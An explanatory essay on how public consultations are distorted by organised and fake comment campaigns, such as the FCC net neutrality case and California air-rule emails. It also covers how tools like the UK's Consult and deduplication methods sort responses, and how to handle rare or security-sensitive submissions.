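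People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the number of submissions mostly shows how well each side has organised. Suppose 30% of a region's million adults oppose a change and 70% support it. If a campaign group persuades 2% of the opponents to write in, and only 0.1% of the supporters do, the consultation will receive 6,000 submissions against the change and 700 in favour.

- Opponents: 300,000 × 2% = 6,000 submissions
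- Supporters: 700,000 × 0.1% = 700 submissions

About 90% of the submissions oppose a change that most people want, although nobody has cheated.

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, proposed to repeal the net neutrality rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the proposal were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General*.

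| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | 8.5 million | Against |
| One 19-year-old student | 7.7 million | For |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | For |

The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the industry group hired companies to recruit real commenters with prizes such as gift cards, but the companies used people's names without asking them. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband firms knew about the fraud.

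Of the fake submissions, 9.3 million supported the rules and 8.5 million opposed them, but the difference is not evidence of American opinion, because one student's software produced most of the 9.3 million.

Balla, Bull and colleagues (2022), in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, report that only about 6% of the comments were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 arrived in the same second. They still concluded that such comments were not a crisis for federal rulemaking, and they knew of no evidence of widespread harm to the resulting rules. Their conclusion is plausible because American agencies must give reasons for a rule, and a million copies of a letter add no new reasons. But the article came out in April 2022, before ChatGPT made it easy to write thousands of letters that all look different.

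### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have shifted sales from gas heaters to electric ones. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had written. A consultant had hired CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, to generate the emails.

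According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied, of whom two had sent their letters and three knew nothing about them. These replies are compatible with almost any rate of forgery. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 15% to 95%.

GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times report, overstates the evidence in its headline. The article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI, and CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using it in the campaign. The emails probably affected the vote, as people inside the agency told the newspaper. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and the consultant says almost 40 local governments opposed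 the rules.

Opponents of air quality rules in the San Francisco Bay Area used a similar platform, Speak4. According to the Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that wants an investigation, a watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails, and the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten were sent in people's names without their consent. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the supposed senders had not written them.

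Reporters have found forged names in these cases, but not proof that AI wrote the letters. Forged names and computer-generated text need different checks, and ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*, a set of recommendations from a US government advisory body, keeps them separate. A letter that a chatbot wrote from someone's rough notes is computer-generated, but it may be honest.

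An organization can catch many forged names by emailing each sender a link to confirm the submission, though a forger who controls the email addresses could still get through. It needs this check mainly if it plans to report how many people support something. It can accept data from an anonymous laboratory worker because specialists can test the data regardless of who sent them.

### From letters to arguments

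Officials usually begin by removing duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find, but many senders change a few words. Software can break each letter into overlapping runs of, say, five words and calculate

overlap = runs found in both letters / runs found in either letter.

A 200-word letter has 196 runs of five consecutive words. If a sender adds 40 words at the end, the new version has 236 runs, of which 196, or 83%, match the original. A program that treats anything above 80% as a copy would group the two letters, and officials might never see the added words. Those could be the only new information in the campaign, so the software should show reviewers what each sender changed.

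Comparing every pair is impractical, since 22 million comments make about 242 trillion pairs. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used MinHash, a shortcut that compares short numerical fingerprints of the texts, to group 42.3 million comments that 44 US agencies received over ten years. It then extracted claims from representative comments in each group. That suits a study of rulemaking, but a review body that extracted claims only from representative comments could lose the 40 words.

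Matching words also fails if a chatbot rewrites every letter, so officials then have to group submissions by meaning. The CDO Council, which brings together the US government's chief data officers, piloted tools that do this and sort comments by topic, so that each specialist gets the relevant ones. If a body counts arguments instead of letters, it doesn't have to prove that a campaign or a chatbot wrote the letters.

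The next step is to check the sources. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information about AI, and looked up the cited research in scholarly databases. Preprints (papers that have not yet passed peer review) made up 41.9% of the research citations. About 44% of the distinct preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed outlet. Rejecting preprints would therefore exclude a lot of sound work, but specialists need to read them more carefully.

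Reviewers should check whether several citations lead back to the same team. In one case, 38 commenters made more than half of all citations to commenters' own organisations. A database search can expose references that a chatbot has invented, but a genuine local report may also be missing from the databases.

Tran and colleagues left out attachments shorter than two pages, which was reasonable for a study of citations. A review body should not do the same, because a doctor could report an unusual cluster of infections in one paragraph. Spangher and colleagues found specialised knowledge in about 30% of comments overall and in nearly one in ten comments from individuals.

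### Five thousand letters and one set of records

In an invented example, a body's list of risks includes harvests failing in two major grain regions in the same year. This has happened once in 100 years of records, so specialists put the yearly chance at 1%. Over five years that comes to 4.9%, just inside the 1–5% band.

The body then receives 5,001 submissions. Five thousand are copies of a letter asking it to raise the risk's score because higher food prices would hurt poor families most. The other is from a retired archivist who has found harvest records for the previous 100 years, which show three more double failures.

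The 5,000 letters all contain the same argument, which is about impact. Officials check whether the impact score already includes harm to poor families. If it does, they say so and leave the score unchanged. If it doesn't, they need to reconsider the score, as they would if only one person had written.

The archivist's records bring the total to four failures in 200 years, or 2% a year. The chance over five years becomes

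1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%,

which is in the next band up. This is enough to trigger a rescoring, but not to move the risk automatically. Specialists first have to check that the records are genuine, that they define a failed harvest in the same way, and that farming has not changed too much for them to be useful. Four events also leave a wide range, from about 0.5% to 5% a year.

### What happens to strength of feeling

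One objection is that 5,000 people cared enough to sign a prepared letter, yet the body gave it only one line in a table. For someone with little time, signing such a letter may be the only practical way to take part. Spangher and colleagues cite the legal scholar Nina Mendelson, who argues that agencies should take ordinary people's comments seriously as expressions of democratic preference.

This objection does not apply to likelihood, since worrying about harvest failures does not make them more likely. It has some merit for impact, because how much a kind of harm should count is partly for the public to decide. But the letters are a poor measure of the public's view, because nobody knows how many people saw the campaign and declined to sign, and clicking on a prepared letter takes little effort.

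A representative survey of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. Organisers can also use it to ask how strongly people feel and what they would give up to reduce the risk. But if a danger mainly threatens one person in a thousand, the survey will probably reach about one of them, while a campaign might bring in hundreds. Organisers can correct for this by interviewing extra people from that group.

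A large campaign can still be a good reason to commission a survey. The body could also publish the number of confirmed senders beside the argument, as long as it keeps that number out of the score.

### How the Consult tool sorts responses

The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to help analyse them, and the Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes how the tool works.

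1. Software groups the responses to each question by topic and proposes a list of themes.
2. Officials who know the policy add, edit or remove themes.
3. A language model assigns one or more of the approved themes to each response.
4. A dashboard shows how often each theme appears and lets officials read the original responses.

For a review of the water industry, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, according to Think Digital Partners (2025). Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, a job that would have taken weeks by hand. In a separate trial, reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per response. At that speed, the experts could have checked about 4,200 responses in 22 hours, so they presumably did not check most of the 50,000 individually.

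That trial used a consultation on disability benefits by the Department for Work and Pensions. In total, 125 reviewers checked the themes that Consult had assigned to 87,738 responses. The evaluators measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a reviewer assigns themes A and C to a response and Consult assigns only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

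| Comparison | Identical themes | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers | 65% | 0.710 |

Reviewers saw Consult's answers before giving their own, which could explain why its answers appear to match theirs better than theirs match each other. Suppose two reviewers each accept 73% of Consult's answers, and their changes are independent and never the same. They will match each other on only 0.73 × 0.73, or 53%, of responses, even though each matches Consult on 73%. In a fairer test, reviewers would choose themes before seeing Consult's.

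The evaluators also tested Consult on answers to three questions submitted through a campaign linked to an outside website. In the first phase, Consult's F1 scores against the two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the reviewers' score of 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, Consult scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. The evaluators describe this as a marked improvement by Consult, but changes to the themes or less critical reviewers could also explain the higher score.

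Consult has done fairly well elsewhere. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) report an F1 of 0.76 on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and the order of themes by frequency nearly matched the experts' order. The evidence is good enough to justify using Consult to sort large numbers of responses, provided that people still read the ones that could change a decision.

American agencies have begun using similar tools. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse comments, and that former officials warn courts could overturn decisions made with the help of AI. An agency's decision would be easier to defend if the agency could show that a person had read each distinct argument.

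### Keeping rare arguments in view

Consult's dashboard shows the most common themes. The archivist's records are one submission in 5,001, so no list of common themes would include them.

The benefits trial did not test for this kind of loss. Its evaluators left themes with fewer than 5% of responses out of their check on rankings. Reviewers marked 4.5% of responses as fitting none of the themes, which the evaluators took as a sign that no common theme was missing. That is a fair reading, but 4.5% is still about 3,200 responses, and for a list of catastrophic risks, a person should read those first. When reviewers changed Consult's answers, they added almost three times as many themes as they removed, so Consult missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones.

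Summarizing submissions can lose even more information. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models summarize sets of 1,000 opinions. Every model's summaries were worse at representing people who thought their view was in the minority than at representing everyone else.

Spangher and colleagues found a related bias when they asked models to write comments on 558 real proposals. About 60% of one model's claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and it almost never argued from experience. The researchers fear that an agency relying on a summary with the same bias would learn only what a typical lawyer thinks. This evidence is indirect, since writing a comment is a different task from summarising one, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But an agency could easily test a summary by planting a few unusual arguments among the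 submissions and checking whether the summary includes them.

The British transport department's tool lists rare themes separately as "golden insights", according to Highways Magazine. Without human help, it found about 75% of the themes that people had identified. A body ranking risks could also have a model check each submission, whatever its theme, for data, sources or ways the disaster could happen that the current entry lacks. A person would then read every submission the model flagged and a random sample of the rest.

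Officials can also use a model only to find relevant submissions. In a talk to STAC (2026), a scientific advisory committee for Chesapeake Bay, the speaker quoted an interviewee who uses AI as an index to find relevant letters, not to summarize them.

### Submissions that could help an attacker

The most useful submission may be too dangerous for the body to publish. An engineer might show how someone could shut down several water plants through software the plants share, or a biologist might explain how to alter a virus so that a vaccine no longer works. Either submission could justify giving the risk a higher score, but publishing it could help someone cause the disaster.

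The consultation form should therefore ask people to keep such details out of the main text box and offer a secure way to send them. Some people will ignore the request, so staff should screen every submission before it appears online or goes to an AI service run by an outside company. A few specialists with security clearance can assess the dangerous ones and warn whoever can fix the problem. The body can say publicly that new evidence raised its estimate for attacks on water supplies, without explaining how such an attack would work.

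Grouping related submissions can create a security risk. One submission might name the software that a water company uses, another might mention that the company rarely updates it, and a third might list the plants that depend on it. Each is fairly harmless alone, but together they could help someone plan an attack. The staff who sort submissions should screen the grouped summaries as well as the original submissions.

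Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to challenge weak evidence, and a company might call a submission dangerous to avoid embarrassment. The review body, not the sender or the company, should therefore decide whether to withhold details, and an independent expert should check both the decision and the evidence. Where possible, the secrecy should have an expiry date. The body can publish a software flaw once the company has repaired it, but instructions for altering a virus may have to stay secret indefinitely.
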